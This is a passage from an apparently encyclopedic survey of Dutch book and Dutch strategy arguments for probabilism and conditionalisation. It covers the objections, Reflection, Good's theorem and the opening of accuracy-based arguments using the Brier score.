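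A better answer doesn't depend on anyone placing a bet. A person who refuses to gamble may still judge that $75 is a fair price for the rain ticket and $30 for the no-rain ticket. Together, the tickets are certain to pay exactly $100, so on this answer the mistake is judging $105 to be a fair price for both, and refusing to trade doesn't correct it. This was Ramsey's idea, and Christensen later developed a version discussed below.

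### When prices and credences diverge

Premise 1 treats the value of money as linear, so that $100 is worth a hundred times as much as $1. Hájek gives the example of someone who needs $1 for the bus home and will accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it. They will pay a high price for a betting ticket because they need the bus fare, so the price doesn't show that they have a high credence.

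De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, since the value of money is nearly linear over small amounts, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not take small bets seriously. The alternative is to have the tickets pay in utility instead of dollars. This solves the problem in principle, but the usual way to define utility is through a representation theorem like Ramsey's, which is already an argument for probabilism. Hájek concludes that the Dutch book argument may then be redundant.

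Sometimes a bet is a poor guide to credence, whatever it pays in. You might think that if the CIA is spying on you, you are very unlikely ever to know, because it is good at hiding. Suppose a ticket pays if you know about the spying and refunds your money if there isn't any. You could find out that the CIA was spying on you only by coming to know it, and then the ticket would pay. So the ticket is worth a lot to you, although your credence that you will know, given that the CIA is spying, is low.

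These cases show that a credence is not the same as a betting price. A defender of the argument can accept this and restrict premise 1 to people who care only about the payout, and care about it linearly, but must then explain why the conclusion holds for everyone else.

### The package principle

The Dutch book against someone who violates additivity combines several bets. It works only if you value the set of bets at the sum of the values you put on each, an assumption known as the package principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to risk $4 on both, because they don't want to risk walking home.

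Moving from dollars to utility helps with some of these cases, but not all. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him betting on politics. If he bets on Labour, he should lower his credence in her good mood, so he cannot price the two bets separately and add the prices. We could limit the argument to bets that don't interfere with each other. But then it would not show anything wrong with someone whose only incoherent credences were about Labour and her mood, and probabilism is supposed to rule out every violation of the probability laws.

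A more direct challenge is to reject the principle even where nothing interferes. Someone could price the rain ticket at $75 and the no-rain ticket at $30 but offer only $100 for both, because the pair is certain to pay $100. They would then avoid the sure loss. But once they have paid $75 for the rain ticket, the no-rain ticket is worth only $25 to them, although it was worth $30 a minute earlier and their opinion about the weather hasn't changed. If they care only about the payout, it is hard to see what could explain the change, unless one of the original prices was wrong.

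The principle that bets acceptable one by one are also acceptable together is hard to defend when there are infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces and letting Eve eat as many as she likes, on condition that she will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much as possible. Each piece is worth eating on its own, but eating them all would get her expelled. So a person can reasonably accept each of infinitely many bets and reject the whole set. This undermines the Dutch book argument for Kolmogorov's extension of additivity to infinite series of propositions. It doesn't affect the Dutch book arguments for the three basic axioms, which need at most three bets.

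### Sure gains

If a set of bets guarantees you a loss, taking the other side of every bet guarantees you a gain. The person who would buy both weather tickets for $105 would also sell them for $105, pay out $100, and keep $5 whatever the weather. Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a Czech book. If being open to sure losses is a reason to obey the laws of probability, being open to sure gains looks like an equally good reason to break them.

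Hájek's solution is that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in no rain will sell the rain ticket for its fair price of $75 and the no-rain ticket for $30, which is $5 more than they think it is worth. They make the same sure gain, but they avoid the sure loss because they will not buy the no-rain ticket for $30. People who obey the laws can still accept sure gains, but they never accept a finite set of bets that is sure to lose. The proof of the converse theorem still works, because favourable bets can only raise the average.

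### Would an incoherent person take the bets?

In 2013 the philosopher Brian Hedden raised a different problem for premise 1. Suppose that the person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 decides whether to buy the rain ticket by working out its expected value. They stand to gain $25 if it rains and to lose $75 if it doesn't. Weighting each amount by their credence gives

0.75 × $25 − 0.30 × $75 = −$3.75.

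Given their own credences, $75 is too much to pay for the rain ticket. The most they should pay is $100 × 0.75 / 1.05, or $71.43, and the most they should pay for the no-rain ticket is $28.57. These prices add up to $100, so buying both tickets does not guarantee a loss. The $75 price came from weighting the possible loss by 0.25, which assumes that credences in rain and no rain add up to 1. Premise 1 therefore assumes part of what the argument was meant to prove.

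Pettigrew's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) reviews arguments of this kind and the main objections to them. In a 2019 article, he had offered two replies to Hedden's objection. The first is that when the two pricing rules disagree, a person may rationally follow either. Someone with incoherent credences is then permitted, even if not required, to accept a Dutch book. Nobody with coherent credences is permitted to, because for them the rules always agree. The second reply is that even Hedden should accept the simple price in a few very limited cases. Pettigrew shows that these cases, together with the rule of maximising expected utility, support an argument for probabilism that does not need a Dutch book.

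The permissive reply works only if a person may pay $75 for a ticket that their own calculation values at less, which Hedden's supporters can reasonably deny. But his objection protects only some incoherent people from a sure loss. Suppose that your credences in any proposition and its negation add up to 1, and that you give credence 0.3 to drawing a red ball, 0.3 to a white one, and 0.5 to "red or white". The expected-value calculation now agrees with the simple rule, and your prices for $100 tickets are $30, $30 and $50. A bookie can sell you the first two and buy the third from you, and you lose $10 whichever ball is drawn.

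### A symptom of inconsistency?

Even if all these replies succeed, they may give the wrong kind of reason to obey the laws of probability. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Thought Police that tortured anyone who violated those laws. Everyone would then have an excellent reason to obey, but it would have nothing to do with whether their opinions were reasonable. Avoiding losses to a bookie seems to be the same kind of practical reason.

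Several philosophers reply that the loss only illustrates a fault that is already there. Tickets on H1 and H2 together pay the same as a single ticket on "H1 or H2" in every possible case. Brad Armendt says that someone who prices the pair differently from the single ticket has a divided mind, because they value the same thing in two ways. This reading answers several objections, because it no longer matters whether there are any bookies, whether the person would refuse to bet, or whether they might end up with a sure gain.

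Christensen wanted to remove the reference to behaviour altogether. On his account, a credence of 0.75 in rain *sanctions* certain odds as fair, in the sense of justifying them, whether or not you will bet or would like to. He considers what he calls simple agents, who value only money, and value it linearly. If a simple agent's credences sanction as fair a set of bets that logic alone guarantees will lose money, something is wrong with those credences. He argues that because the problem is in the credences, anyone else who has them has the same problem, whatever they value.

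The argument is weakest where it moves from simple agents to everyone else. Credences alone don't sanction any bet, because a bet is fair or unfair only relative to what someone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the simple agent's case therefore shows a fault in a combination of credences and preferences, and that the same credences might be harmless with different preferences. Christensen can reply that it would be odd to blame the preferences. If you are more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, your mistake seems to be about the weather, and changing what you want would not correct it.

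Whether the argument gives an epistemic reason, one that concerns the quality of the opinions themselves, depends on what credences are for. If part of having a credence of 0.3 is that it should set the value you put on a ticket, then valuing the same payouts at both $60 and $50 is a fault in your opinions, and you can discover it without looking at the world, as you can with a contradiction. De Finetti seems to have thought of credences this way. Berkovitz argues that he took probability to be a guide to life under uncertainty, so dismissing the argument as merely practical begs the question against him. But someone who thinks the sole aim of credences is to represent the world can accept every step of the mathematics and conclude only that we should *price* tickets consistently. Those who want a reason that doesn't mention value have looked to accuracy instead, which a later section discusses.

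### The price of the result

The second axiom gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so probabilism requires everyone to be certain of all of them, however complicated. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Some versions of the argument extend the axiom to all necessary truths, including those of mathematics.

If you have not looked up the millionth digit of pi, it seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. These credences add up to 1, but one of the ten propositions is necessarily true and the other nine are necessarily false, so the extended axiom requires a credence of 1 in the true one and 0 in the rest. A bookie with a computer could work out the digit and buy from you, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if that digit is correct. You would lose $90 in every possible case, but you could not have found this out by checking whether your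 credences added up to 1.

Forced betting makes the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who must announce a price for a bet on a claim that they know is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price between $0 and $1 exposes them to a sure loss, while $0 or $1 might avoid a loss. Announcing $0 or $1 may therefore be better, but it would be unreasonable to become certain for that reason, because their evidence supports a credence somewhere in the middle.

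We could weaken the requirement by applying the second axiom only to the simplest logical truths, such as "it will rain or it won't", which a mechanical check can identify. But then the converse theorem fails. A person could obey all three axioms, bet against a slightly more complex logical truth such as "if this ball is red, then something is red", and lose for certain. Applying the axiom to all logical truths prevents this loss, but no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. We could instead count a loss as sure only if the person could work it out in advance. The argument would then not rule out the credence of 0.1 in each digit of pi, but it would not support full probabilism either.

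Hájek accepts that the argument concerns an ideal of rationality for logically omniscient agents rather than for human beings, which leaves open how the ideal applies to us. If you don't know a digit of pi, spreading your credence evenly over the ten possibilities exposes you to a sure loss. Having no opinion would avoid the loss, but it would not be more rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that coherence may be one of several ideals, and that it can conflict with others, such as respecting the evidence we have. Such a conflict does not excuse the person with credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain, who can find their mistake by adding the two numbers.

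## Why should belief change by conditionalisation?

The Dutch book arguments concern only the credences a person holds at one time. So do the laws of probability, as the first section showed with the person whose credences jumped between Monday and Tuesday. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this point in 1967, and it means that conditionalisation needs its own argument.

The best-known argument uses a Dutch strategy, a plan of bets made before and after learning that guarantees a loss to someone who follows a given updating rule. David Lewis wrote the argument in 1972 as a course handout. Paul Teller published it the following year, crediting Lewis, and Lewis (1999) published the handout itself as *Why conditionalize?*.

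### The Dutch strategy

Suppose you will hear a weather forecast this evening. Let E be that it predicts rain and H that it will rain tomorrow. Your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in "H and E" is 0.3, so c(H|E) is 0.6, and you think that a forecast of rain would be some evidence of rain. But your plan is to have a credence of only 0.5 in rain if you hear the forecast predict it. A bookie who knows your credences and your plan can make three trades with you:

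1. This afternoon, the bookie sells you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and refunds its price if the forecast doesn't predict rain. You pay 60 cents, because c(H|E) is 0.6.
2. The bookie also sells you a side ticket that pays 10 cents if the forecast predicts rain. You pay 5 cents, because c(E) is 0.5.
3. If the forecast does predict rain, the bookie buys the rain ticket back from you this evening for 50 cents, which is your fair price by then.

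| | No rain forecast | Rain forecast, it rains | Rain forecast, it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for 60 cents | 0 | +40 | −60 |
| Side ticket, bought for 5 cents | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Rain ticket, sold for 50 cents | no trade | −50 | +50 |
| Total in cents | −5 | −5 | −5 |

You lose 5 cents whatever happens. Buying at 60 and selling at 50 costs you 10 cents if the forecast predicts rain and nothing if it doesn't, and the side ticket spreads this loss evenly over the two cases. If you had planned to move to 0.7, the bookie would have bought the rain ticket from you for 60 cents in the afternoon and sold it back for 70 cents in the evening, again with the side ticket. The sure loss on a $1 ticket is c(E) times the gap between c(H|E) and the credence you plan to have in H after learning E. If c(E) is above zero, only a plan to conditionalise avoids this loss.

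Losing money over time is not in itself a sign of a fault. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes someone with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition who pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on it. Evidence then lowers their credence to 0.4, and they pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on the proposition's negation. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together will pay exactly $1. But nobody with only their information could have planned this loss, since the evidence might have raised their credence instead. In the forecast example, by contrast, the bookie can plan your loss in the afternoon and never needs to know anything that you don't.

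Lewis and Armendt both take the loss to be only a sign that you value the same transaction in two ways. In the afternoon, you think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket on rain if rain is forecast, but you also plan to treat 50 cents as a fair price for that ticket in that case.

The argument also needs the converse result, that people who conditionalise are safe from such strategies. Brian Skyrms proved it in 1987, as Rescorla recounts in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*. If you conditionalise, your afternoon credences are the average of the credences you might have in the evening, weighted by how probable you think each forecast is. In the evening, you will accept only trades whose expected value is zero or better by your credences at that time. Averaged over the possible forecasts, these trades therefore have an expected value of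 zero or better by your afternoon credences too. So do the trades you make in the afternoon, and all your trades together can't lose money in every possible case, because their expected value would then be negative.

### Actual changes, plans and dispositions

The bookie exploited a plan, and planning to conditionalise is different from doing it. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, separates three norms that philosophers have called conditionalisation. Actual conditionalisation, the norm stated in the first section, governs what you do when you learn something. Plan conditionalisation governs the plan you endorse beforehand for each piece of evidence you might get. Dispositional conditionalisation governs how you are disposed to respond to each piece of evidence, whether or not you have thought about it. Someone might plan to conditionalise but panic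 and fail to do it, or conditionalise out of habit without having planned to.

The Dutch strategy theorem supports the norms for plans and dispositions, because the bookie has to know in the afternoon whether your evening credence will be above or below 0.6. If you had no plan or settled disposition and simply found yourself at 0.5 after the forecast, nobody could have arranged a loss for you in advance.

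To get from there to actual conditionalisation, we need further premises. We might say that a rational person plans for every piece of evidence they could receive and then carries out the plan. But Bas van Fraassen has denied that rationality requires people to make such plans, and Pettigrew has elsewhere denied that it requires them to follow through. Alternatively, we might say that anyone who changes their credences must be showing some disposition, and that the theorem applies to that disposition.

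D. Kaplan, a student at Princeton in 1972, and Gilbert Harman both pointed out that the bookie must know in advance how you will respond to evidence. Lewis granted that the bookie cannot safely exploit people who don't know how they will respond, but he replied that being unable to tell in advance how an experience would change your beliefs is itself a kind of irrationality. He may be right, but the betting argument doesn't establish this, and without it the argument doesn't apply to people who can't predict their own responses.

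### Updating at random

Pettigrew imagines a meteorologist, Condi, who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Panama City and Pensacola are in Florida, and Mobile and Biloxi are not. She is about to ask a friend whether it hit Florida. The table gives her credences as percentages.

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
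| "Florida", if she conditionalises | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not Florida", if she conditionalises | 0 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| "Florida", on her own rule | 70 or 80 | 30 or 20 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not Florida", on her own rule | 0 | 0 | 70 or 80 | 30 or 20 |

Condi's rule allows two responses to each answer, neither of which is the one conditionalisation requires, yet no Dutch strategy works against her. Suppose a bookie sells her a $75 ticket that pays $100 if the hurricane hit Panama City and refunds her money if it missed Florida. If she hears "Florida" and moves to 70 per cent for Panama City, the bookie can buy the ticket back for $70, and she loses $5. But if she moves to 80 per cent, she won't sell for less than $80, so the bookie must either pay her a profit or leave her with a ticket that might be worth $100.

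The general reason is that her original credences are a weighted average of the credences she might end up with. Weighting each of her responses to "Florida" by 0.4 and each of her responses to "not Florida" by 0.1 gives back her original 60 per cent for Panama City, 20 for Pensacola, 15 for Mobile and 5 for Biloxi. Pettigrew proves that any rule with positive weights like these is safe, provided each response makes the person certain of the evidence.

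He also proves that for any new credences that make you certain of your evidence, some rule of this kind allows them. The Dutch strategy argument therefore can't show that Condi was wrong to move to 70 per cent unless we add an assumption that Pettigrew calls Deterministic Updating, that a rule should allow exactly one response to each piece of evidence. This is an awkward assumption for subjective Bayesians to make without a reason, since they let people choose their initial credences so freely.

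Whether Condi's rule is reasonable seems to depend on why she thinks she chooses 70 or 80. If she thinks she tends to choose 80 when the hurricane has hit Panama City, perhaps because of clues she can't put into words, then her choice is further evidence, and her rule amounts to conditionalising on both "Florida" and that choice. If she thinks her choice is like a coin toss, she is letting chance change her opinion about the hurricane. That looks like a mistake, and Good's theorem, discussed at the end of this section, helps to explain why.

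### Evidence that overlaps

Lewis assumed that your possible experiences form an evidence partition, a set of possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which is true and will be learned. The forecast meets this assumption because it will either predict rain or not. Gallow shows that without the assumption, the person who conditionalises can be the one who loses money.

In a version of his example, a room contains a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/3. You know that when you go in, you will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere, but not both. Learning that it is green rules out the blue sphere, and learning that it is a sphere rules out the green cube. Either way, conditionalising raises your credence in the green sphere to 1/2. So before you go in, a bookie can pay you $2 for a ticket that pays $6 if the object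 is a green sphere. Afterwards, the bookie can sell it back to you for $3, so you lose $1 whatever you learn.

Suppose two other people have the same credences as you. One knows that she will learn the object's colour, and the other knows that he will learn its shape. Their possible evidence does form a partition, so by the Dutch strategy argument they should conditionalise. If the right response to evidence depends only on your earlier credences and the evidence, you should respond to "green" as she does and to "sphere" as he does, but then you lose $1. Gallow concludes that defenders of conditionalisation cannot keep the argument's premise that rational people are never open to a Dutch strategy. Someone who keeps that premise must accept that the right response also depends on what else you might have learned.

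A natural reply is that you learn both the object's colour and that its colour is what you were shown. Suppose that if the object is a green sphere, you are equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. Then you are half as likely to learn "green" if the object is a green sphere as if it is a green cube. Conditionalising on the fact that you learned "green" leaves your credence in the green sphere at 1/3, and the bookie makes nothing. Hild recommended updating in this way, and Schoenfield has since defended it on grounds of accuracy.

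Gallow objects that this rule goes beyond your evidence if you have learned only that the object is green, and not that you have learned this. That is hard to imagine in a lit room, but easier when perception is vague. Williamson has argued that when we judge something by eye, we often can't tell exactly what our evidence is, and then the possible pieces of evidence may overlap. So the partition assumption seems to hold for thermometers, forecasts and answers to yes-or-no questions. The Dutch strategy argument is secure in those cases, but it doesn't show that we should always conditionalise on what we see.

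### Evidence that is false

Lewis also assumed that you never become certain of something false. He was writing about an ideal person who cannot mistake the evidence. In 2020 Michael Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments for conditionalisation all rely on this assumption, and that the Dutch strategy fails without it.

Suppose the forecast didn't predict rain, but you mishear it, and you and the bookie are both certain that it did. You get a refund on the rain ticket you bought in the afternoon and lose 5 cents on the side ticket. But you have also sold the bookie a ticket on rain for 50 cents, with no refund. You lose 55 cents in all if it rains and gain 45 cents if it stays dry, so the loss is no longer guaranteed. *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a plan that loses 8 cents when the evidence is true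 can gain 32 cents when it is false.

Rescorla solves the problem by changing the evening trade so that the bookie buys a ticket that is called off if the forecast didn't in fact predict rain. If you are certain it did, you see no difference between this ticket and an ordinary one, so you will still sell it for 50 cents. If you are certain it didn't, you expect the trade to be called off and have no reason to refuse it. You now lose 5 cents whatever the forecast was and whatever you thought you heard.

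Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, reaches the same conclusion by a more general argument. He proves that you are open to a sure loss unless your present credences are a weighted average of all the credences you might have later. Conditionalisation then follows by arithmetic. In the forecast example, suppose you will become certain this evening either that the forecast predicted rain or that it didn't. Your credence in E will be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the first case must have a weight of 0.5 to give your present credence of 0.5. Your credence in "H and E" will also be 0 in the second case. Since it is 0.3 now, it must be 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6, in the first case. You will be certain of E in that case, so your credence in H must also be 0.6. The calculation works even if what you become certain of is false.

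A simpler repair would be to ignore the cases in which the evidence is false, since by then you have ruled them out. Staffel and De Bona think this is too weak, because it would show only that people who fail to conditionalise lose money according to their own beliefs. A sensible person knows that they are sometimes certain of false things, and may wonder whether conditionalising is still the best policy in those cases. The improved arguments show that it is, given the certainty, but not that the person should have become certain. For example, a scientist who conditionalises on faulty data has handled it correctly, but might have been careless in accepting it.

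### "If" sentences

In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang discuss a case where ordinary judgement seems to conflict with conditionalisation. Someone has rolled a fair die. Your credence that it landed on an even number is 1/2, and your credence in "if it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2" is 1/3. You then learn that the number was even. You should now be certain of the "if" sentence, because 2 is the only even number among 1, 2 and 3.

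But conditionalisation can't take you from 1/3 to 1. Your credence that the number is even and the "if" sentence is true can't be more than 1/3, your credence in the "if" sentence alone. Dividing by 1/2, your credence that the number is even, gives at most 2/3. So your certainty should leave you open to a Dutch strategy, and it seems to. For example, before you learn anything, you pay a bookie $11 for a ticket that pays you $25 if the number is even. The bookie pays you $10 for a ticket that pays the bookie $30 if the number is even and the "if" sentence is true. If the number is even, you then pay the bookie $25 for a ticket that pays you $30 if the "if" sentence is true. You lose $1 in every case.

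McNamara and Zhang reply that one of these cases may not be a real possibility. The loss is guaranteed only if it is possible that the number is even and you lose the final bet. But you were certain all along that if the number was even, then if it was 1, 2 or 3, it was 2. So you could be certain from the start that if the bookie offers you the final bet, you will win it. They propose a more general rule that after learning A, your credence in B should equal your old credence in "if A, then B", conditional on A. On most theories of conditionals, this agrees with conditionalisation when B contains no "if".

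The conflict may arise only if we treat "if it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2" as a proposition with its own place in the calculation. Suppose instead that your credence in this sentence is just your conditional credence in 2, given 1, 2 or 3. Before you learn anything, this is 1/3. Conditionalising on "even" leaves you with a credence of 1/3 in each of 2, 4 and 6, so your conditional credence in 2, given 1, 2 or 3, becomes 1, which is the intuitive answer.

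### Earlier and later selves

In 1991 David Christensen, whose version of the Dutch book argument appeared in the last section, rejected Dutch strategy arguments altogether. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.4 in rain and another has a credence of 0.6. A bookie can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from the first for 40 cents and sell it to the second for 60 cents. Together they are certain to lose 20 cents. Nobody thinks this shows that either of them is irrational, or that people should always agree, even if they share a bank account. Christensen argued that a sure loss divided between your earlier and later selves doesn't show that you are irrational either.

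Lewis's interpretation provides an answer for plans. In the forecast example, the conflict already exists in the afternoon. You think a rain ticket is worth 60 cents if the forecast predicts rain, but you also endorse selling it for 50 cents in that case. You hold both valuations at once, whereas neither of the two people with different credences accepts both prices.

Christensen's objection is much stronger against actual conditionalisation. Suppose you planned to conditionalise, but this evening you hear the forecast predict rain and settle on 0.5 anyway. Your new credence conflicts only with an opinion you used to have. Subjective Bayesians allow two people with the same evidence to have different credences, so they need a special reason to say that you can't differ from your earlier self. Conditionalisation is easier to defend on Keynes's logical view, which says that your credence this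 afternoon should be the degree to which your evidence supports rain, and your credence this evening should be the degree to which the same evidence and the forecast together support it. The ratio formula connects these two numbers, so anyone who gets both right will have conditionalised.

### Reflection

Van Fraassen showed in 1984 that Dutch strategies also support a much more controversial principle, which he called Reflection. Under this principle, your credence in a proposition now, given that your credence in it tomorrow will be x, should be x. It follows that your credence now should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how probable you think each is.

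Reflection is often sensible. If you were sure that tomorrow's test results would leave you 90 per cent confident of a diagnosis, it would be odd to be only 50 per cent confident now. If you are certain that you will learn the true member of an evidence partition and conditionalise on it, your credences already satisfy Reflection. In the forecast example, suppose your credence in rain is 0.5. It will rise to 0.6 if the forecast predicts rain and fall to 0.4 if it doesn't, and these average to 0.5.

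Critics responded with cases like that of Ulysses, who knows that the Sirens' song will impair his judgement. Suppose his credence that it is safe to steer towards them is 0.05, and he is certain it will be 0.9 when he hears them. Reflection requires him to have a credence of 0.9 now. If he refuses, a bookie can buy from him for 5 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is safe, then sell it back to him for 90 cents during the song. He is certain to lose 85 cents. Yet he is surely right to keep his low credence and have his crew tie him to the mast. People who expect to be drunk or to lose their memories are in a similar position.

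If sure losses don't show that Ulysses is irrational, they may not show that people who fail to conditionalise are irrational either. Christensen drew this conclusion, while van Fraassen accepted both conditionalisation and Reflection. Others have looked for a difference between the two Dutch strategies. R. A. Briggs argues that the strategy against people who don't conditionalise reveals incoherence, while the one against people who violate Reflection reveals only self-doubt. This seems right for plans. Ulysses predicts that he will pay 90 cents for the ticket but doesn't endorse doing so, and he can expect to make a mistake without contradicting himself. Someone who plans to adopt a credence of 0.5 after a rain forecast does endorse the corresponding price. However, this distinction weakens the case for dispositional conditionalisation, since a person can also know about a bad disposition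 and disapprove of it.

Van Fraassen had a deeper reason for accepting Reflection. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains that he thought stating your own credence is making a commitment, much as promising is, rather than describing yourself, as when you state your height. On this view, if Ulysses says that he thinks the rocks are dangerous but will soon think them safe, he is doing something a little like making a promise while announcing that he will break it. Van Fraassen (1995) later answered the Ulysses cases and defended the principle without using Dutch strategies. But Ulysses doesn't seem to break any commitment when he asks for the ropes. He is acting on the opinion he has committed himself to, and protecting it from a later one that he has good reason to distrust.

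Critics also dispute whether the Dutch strategy argument for Reflection works on its own terms, because they say it assumes that people are certain what their own credences are. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, find that the disagreement depends on whether people who lack this certainty are still known to act reliably on their credences.

Reflection can conflict with conditionalisation. In the example of the green sphere, you know that if you conditionalise on the object's colour or shape, your credence in the green sphere will rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Reflection therefore requires you to move to 1/2 now. But if you do, and divide the rest equally between the other two possibilities, conditionalising will raise your credence to 2/3, so you should move to 2/3 now, then to 4/5, and so on. Hild used this regress to argue that we should give up conditionalisation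 when the possible evidence overlaps.

### Good's theorem

Another argument for conditionalisation does not depend on a bookie. It began with a puzzle that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 about the logical view of probability. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse, and the probability that it will win given only that a champion jockey will ride it differs from the probability given everything you know. On the logical view, both probabilities correctly state how far some evidence supports a conclusion. So why is it better to base your bet on the one that uses more evidence? Keynes had asked a similar question in 1921 and found it "highly perplexing".

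I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before you choose never has lower expected utility than choosing without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of this result. Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved the theorem in 1954.

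In the two-urn example from the first section, three quarters of the balls in urn A are black, one quarter of those in urn B are black, and your credence that the urn in front of you is A is 1/2. Someone offers you $100 for naming the urn correctly. If you guess now, your chance of being right is 0.5, so the guess is worth $50. If you can first draw a ball for free, your best answer is "A" if it is black and "B" if it is white. Either way, your credence in your answer will be 0.75, so the decision is worth $75.

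The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. Before the draw, your credences are 3/8 in "A and black", 1/8 in "A and white", 1/8 in "B and black" and 3/8 in "B and white". If you guess without looking, you must take both numbers for one urn, which add up to 1/2. If you look first, you can take the larger number for each colour, 3/8 for black and 3/8 for white, which add up to 3/4. In general, choosing the best option for each piece of evidence and then adding can't give a smaller total than adding first and then choosing one option. It gives a larger total only if the evidence might change your choice. For example, if your initial credence in urn A were 0.9, you would say "A" whatever colour you drew, so the free draw would not help you.

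Good assumed that you would conditionalise on the evidence, but his reasoning also gives an argument for doing so. For each colour you might draw, conditionalising leads you to the guess that, by your present credences, is most likely to be right given that colour. Any other plan chooses from the same guesses, so by those credences it can't do better. If you plan to ignore the ball, you expect to be right half the time, and if you plan to take black as a sign of urn B, a quarter of the time. Peter Brown generalised this in 1976. He considered rules that allow only one response to each piece of evidence, and showed that, by your present credences, none of them ever has higher expected utility than conditionalising, and each rival has lower expected utility in some decisions.

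This argument also applies to Condi. Suppose that after she learns that the hurricane hit Florida, someone offers her a $100 ticket on Panama City for $78. If she conditionalises, the ticket is worth $75 to her and she refuses it. On her own rule, she buys it whenever she settles on 80 per cent. If she thinks that her choice between 70 and 80 is no evidence of where the hurricane hit, then by her present credences she loses $3 on average each time she buys. Pettigrew shows that this holds generally if we value a random rule by averaging over the responses it allows. But if we let Condi have credences about which response she will choose, and treat that choice as evidence of where the hurricane hit, her rule can again be as good as any other.

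This argument assumes less than the Dutch strategy argument. It involves only one decision, so it need not assume that the values of several bets add up or that money has linear value. But it ranks plans by your present credences, so it too supports a norm for plans more directly than a norm for what you later do. It also gives a practical reason for conditionalising, though Greaves and Wallace have given a parallel argument that replaces utility with accuracy.

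According to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, Good's proof assumes that looking does not change what you are looking at. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. The proof also assumes you are certain that you will conditionalise and then choose the best option by your new credences. If you expected someone to tamper with your brain so that you conditionalised on the opposite of what you saw, you would do better not to look.

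The theorem also depends on how we calculate expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. An experimenter who is fairly good at predicting people's choices has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing in it otherwise. Evidential decision theorists, who rate an act by the outcomes they would expect if they learned they had done it, take only the opaque box. Skyrms argues that they would refuse a chance to look inside it first, because whatever they saw, they would then take both boxes, and that would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. Good's theorem fails on their theory, but it holds on Savage's, which separates the acts you choose from the states of the world that you can't affect.

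Skyrms also shows that Good's theorem can hold even when learning involves no partition and no certainty about any proposition. It is enough that your present credences match your expected future credences in the way that Reflection requires. Skyrms treats this condition as a description of what it is to regard a coming change of mind as learning, not as a rule that every change of mind must satisfy. Ulysses, for example, doesn't regard hearing the Sirens as a way of learning whether the rocks are safe, so the theorem gives him no reason to let the song guide his steering.

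## Can the rules be defended without appeal to betting?

Betting arguments show what is wrong with a person's betting prices, but not obviously what is wrong with the credences behind them. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) agreed that a person open to a Dutch book has inconsistent preferences, but thought this did not explain what was wrong with their beliefs. He argued that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are alternative credences that would be more accurate whatever the world turned out to be like. His paper helped start accuracy-first epistemology, which treats closeness to the truth as the fundamental epistemic value and tries to derive the norms of rational credence from it.

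### Measuring inaccuracy

A credence can be nearer to the truth or further from it, whereas an outright belief is either true or false. Joyce compared credences to estimates. If you guess how many hits a baseball player will get in the next ten at-bats, you are right or wrong, but if you estimate the number, closer is better. An estimate of 3.27 can be sensible even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. In the same way, a credence of 0.75 in rain estimates a truth value, which will be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

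The best-known measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. For each proposition, you square the difference between your credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), then add up the squares. Lower scores are better. With credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in no rain, you score 0.125 if it rains and 1.125 if it doesn't.

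Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their opinions. This property is now called strict propriety. A measure is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to be less inaccurate than any others. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.75. To find the expected inaccuracy of some other credence, you average its inaccuracy if it rains and its inaccuracy if it doesn't, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

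| Credence in rain | Expected squared distance from the truth | Expected plain distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expected squared distance is smallest at 0.75, your own credence. The expected plain distance is smallest at 1, so if you measured inaccuracy that way, you would want to become certain of rain without having learned anything.

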